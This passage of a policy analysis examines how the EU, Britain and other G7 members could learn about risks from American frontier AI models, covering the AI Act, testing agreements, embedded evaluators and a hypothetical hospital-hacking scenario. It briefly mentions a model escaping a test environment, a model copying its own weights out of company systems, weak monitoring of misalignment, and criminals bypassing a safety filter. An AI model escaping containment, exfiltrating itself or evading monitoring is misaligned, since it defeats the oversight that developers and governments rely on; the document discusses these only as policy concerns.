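The Act's largest weakness is timing. It does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and developers do not need the Commission's approval to release one. The AI Office will usually get the risk report around launch day, too late to run its own tests before release. Virkkunen's work on a framework for pre-release testing suggests that the Commission also sees this gap.

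The Act's reach also depends on the company wanting to sell in Europe. In September, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so it had presumably not put the model on the EU market, and the Commission had little legal power over it. Such models may be the ones European governments most want to know about.

The rule on incidents is also narrower than France's plan. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If a model escapes from a test environment and someone stops it before it does any damage, the developer may not have to report it. The code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems, but many near misses would fall outside both the Act's definition and the code.

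To use the powers, the Commission needs staff and must be willing to risk American retaliation. Two days before enforcement began, Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* (2026) reported that the EU and Britain were still fine-tuning how they test models. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies. A large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could easily lead to a trade dispute.

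### Britain's agreements with companies

Britain has better access to models than the EU but less legal certainty. Its agreements with developers let UK AISI examine some models before release and with safeguards turned off, which the AI Act doesn't guarantee to anyone. But no statute backs these agreements, which left Britain exposed when the White House asked for first access in September, and Parliament had not yet passed the government's proposed inspection powers.

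The other five governments can't count on seeing what Britain finds. Developers share trade secrets with the institute, so it may need their permission before it sends a result to France or Canada. A warning that leaves out the method of attack would be easier to share, but Britain would still have to decide whether helping France was worth annoying a company or US administration that had only just restored Britain's access.

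Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, thinks testing is not enough, according to Stan. Governments can make hospitals, banks and power networks harder to attack without seeing any unreleased model. This reduces the damage if nobody warns them about a model's new skill, though they still won't know what that skill is.

### A group of the willing

Nothing in the G7's rules prevents the other six countries and the EU from signing a text of their own. They could adopt the French plan almost unchanged, with one contact in each capital and an agreed way to send warnings. A political declaration would be enough, as it is for most G7 work. They would need a binding agreement only if they wanted to exchange classified material.

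Some of the other members already have agreements to build on. In December 2025 Canada signed one on AI with the EU and announced a "digital alliance" with Germany, according to *Canada signs deals to join forces with EU on AI* (Osman, 2025), a report from the G7 meeting in Montreal. Both include plans to help companies adopt AI, which is very different from exchanging test results. Japan holds regular talks on digital policy with France and Germany, and discussed AI with Germany in Berlin on 8 September. It will also host the Hiroshima Friends Group in Tokyo on 17 and 18 February 2027, when the US will chair the G7. With about 70 members, that group is far too large for sharing secrets, but it could help spread a common form for incident reports.

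Such a group would have no access of its own to models, but its members could pool what the Commission obtains by law, what Britain obtains by agreement and what their institutes learn from testing open-weight models. However, the AI Act lets the Commission give confidential information to regulators outside the EU if they have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement. UK AISI and the Canadian institute are not regulators, so it is unclear whether they would qualify.

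It is unclear who would lead a group of the other six. Canada has been the keenest on a new body, its "technology stability board". But when Evan Solomon took office in 2025, he said Canada would not act alone on AI governance if the United States and China weren't interested, according to paNOW. A group of six would give Canada partners, but it would still lack the two countries that build nearly all frontier models.

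BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a closed discussion at the British High Commission in Ottawa, where policy advisers and advocates wanted middle powers to shape rules for AI together, perhaps under Canadian leadership. One participant doubted that a call from Carney to pause AI development would have any effect. That is a fair objection to a pause, but it applies less to a warning system, which doesn't require anyone in Washington or Beijing to stop anything.

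The six have some bargaining power as customers. They could, for example, write the same condition into every public contract for an American model, requiring the supplier to tell them about serious jailbreaks and incidents as quickly as it tells the US government. Anthropic promised Washington such notices in June. A company might agree in order to keep several large governments as clients. But the governments also need the models. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, said in June that countries cut off from advanced AI could find themselves "in an extremely vulnerable position", as Kelvin Chan of the Associated Press reported.

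A wider effort has started at the UN. Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November, where Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to begin talks on a framework for managing AI's risks. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) quotes him as saying that governments too often "are playing catch-up". Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to pursue the idea. UN talks could eventually include China, but they are very unlikely to produce a confidential warning channel for frontier models within a year or two.

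### Evaluators inside the companies

Private evaluators now see more of some American companies than any foreign government does. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR access similar to that of its own employees. METR is an American nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how companies manage the risks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

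OpenAI followed in mid-November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, and Transluce and Goodfire, which both develop ways to examine what happens inside them. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and can publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay may be sensible while engineers repair a fault, but that is also when another government would most want to know about the fault.

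Both arrangements rest on contracts, so the companies can presumably end or decline to renew them. Neither is known to give any government a right to the unredacted findings. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. But bank examiners work for a public regulator, which receives everything they find and can act on it, whereas METR can only publish findings.

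Publication can still be useful. On 20 October METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also saw unpublished examples that led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. An official in Tokyo could learn something important from that conclusion, but couldn't check the examples or tell which weakness to prepare for.

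The EU may get a little further, because its code of practice asks developers to send the AI Office any available reports by outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality. Other governments could ask for something similar, most simply a clause allowing evaluators to brief named officials in allied countries about an urgent danger. The companies might accept this if few officials were named, though Washington could object, as it did to early testing in London.

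### An illustration: a new American model in Europe

Suppose a company in California plans to release a frontier model worldwide on 31 March 2027. It has signed the EU's code and works with UK AISI, and it has given the US government the 30 days of early access that the June 2026 order encourages. The table shows what the Commission and the British and Canadian governments could each learn about the model.

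| | Before release | After release | What Washington could prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | That the model has passed the computing threshold; the developer's risk report, by launch day | Documents on demand, results of its own evaluation, reports of serious incidents | Voluntary early access; some secret details in the report |
| London | Results of its own tests, with safeguards off, if the developer agrees | Results of further tests by agreement, and of any tests on the public version | Testing before release, by asking the developer to wait |
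| Ottawa | Whatever the developer or London chooses to share | Results of tests on the public version, and published reports | Private sharing by the developer |

On 10 March, UK AISI finds that the model can break into a type of software that hospitals use. The developer starts work on a filter. The Commission knows that the model exists but has not yet received the risk report, and it has no right to Britain's results. Canada is probably better placed to get them, since it shares intelligence with Britain through the Five Eyes, but Britain would have no obligation to share them.

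The release goes ahead on the 31st with the filter in place. The Commission now has the developer's report, which should describe the problem and the remedy. Canada has no legal right to such a report. Global News describes the Canadian AI Safety Institute as a source of guidance for policymakers, and the institute can't demand the developer's files. It can test the version on public sale and read whatever the company publishes.

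Companies publish some of that reading because American law requires it. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* explains that California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to write and follow a safety framework. They must also publish it. An official in Ottawa can therefore find out how the company says it handles dangerous hacking skills, though probably not that this model has them. Congress could override the state law.

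In mid-April, criminals get past the filter and shut down the computers of a hospital group in Lyon for days. If this counts as a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the developer must report it to the AI Office within two days of learning that its model was involved. The Commission can then demand the developer's records and evaluate the model. Britain and Canada will probably hear of the attack from the French cybersecurity agency, but they may not learn that an AI model carried it out, because the developer's report is confidential and the agency may not have seen it. A G7 contact group would have been most useful here, and it could have worked without the United States handing over anything.

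Washington could change this scenario at several points. In early March, it could ask the company to keep the model from the British until the American tests were over. If those tests took the full 30 days, the British would lose their chance to find the hospital flaw before the launch. American officials might find the flaw themselves and have the company fix it, which would benefit everyone, or they might use the time mainly to protect American hospitals.

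The US government could also declare some of the test results secret. The EU's code lets a developer leave out of its report anything its country's national security laws forbid it to disclose. The Commission could still evaluate the model, but it would have to find any problems without those results.

An export ban like the one on Anthropic's models in June would go much further. The company would have to cut off its European customers, and the Commission, London and Ottawa would all lose access on the same day. They would also have less need for access, at least until someone stole the model or a Chinese company released an equally capable one. But the ban would cost the company its foreign sales, so Washington can't use it routinely. As long as the model is on sale in Europe, the Commission can test the public version and fine a developer that refuses to answer its questions, whether or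 not the White House approves.
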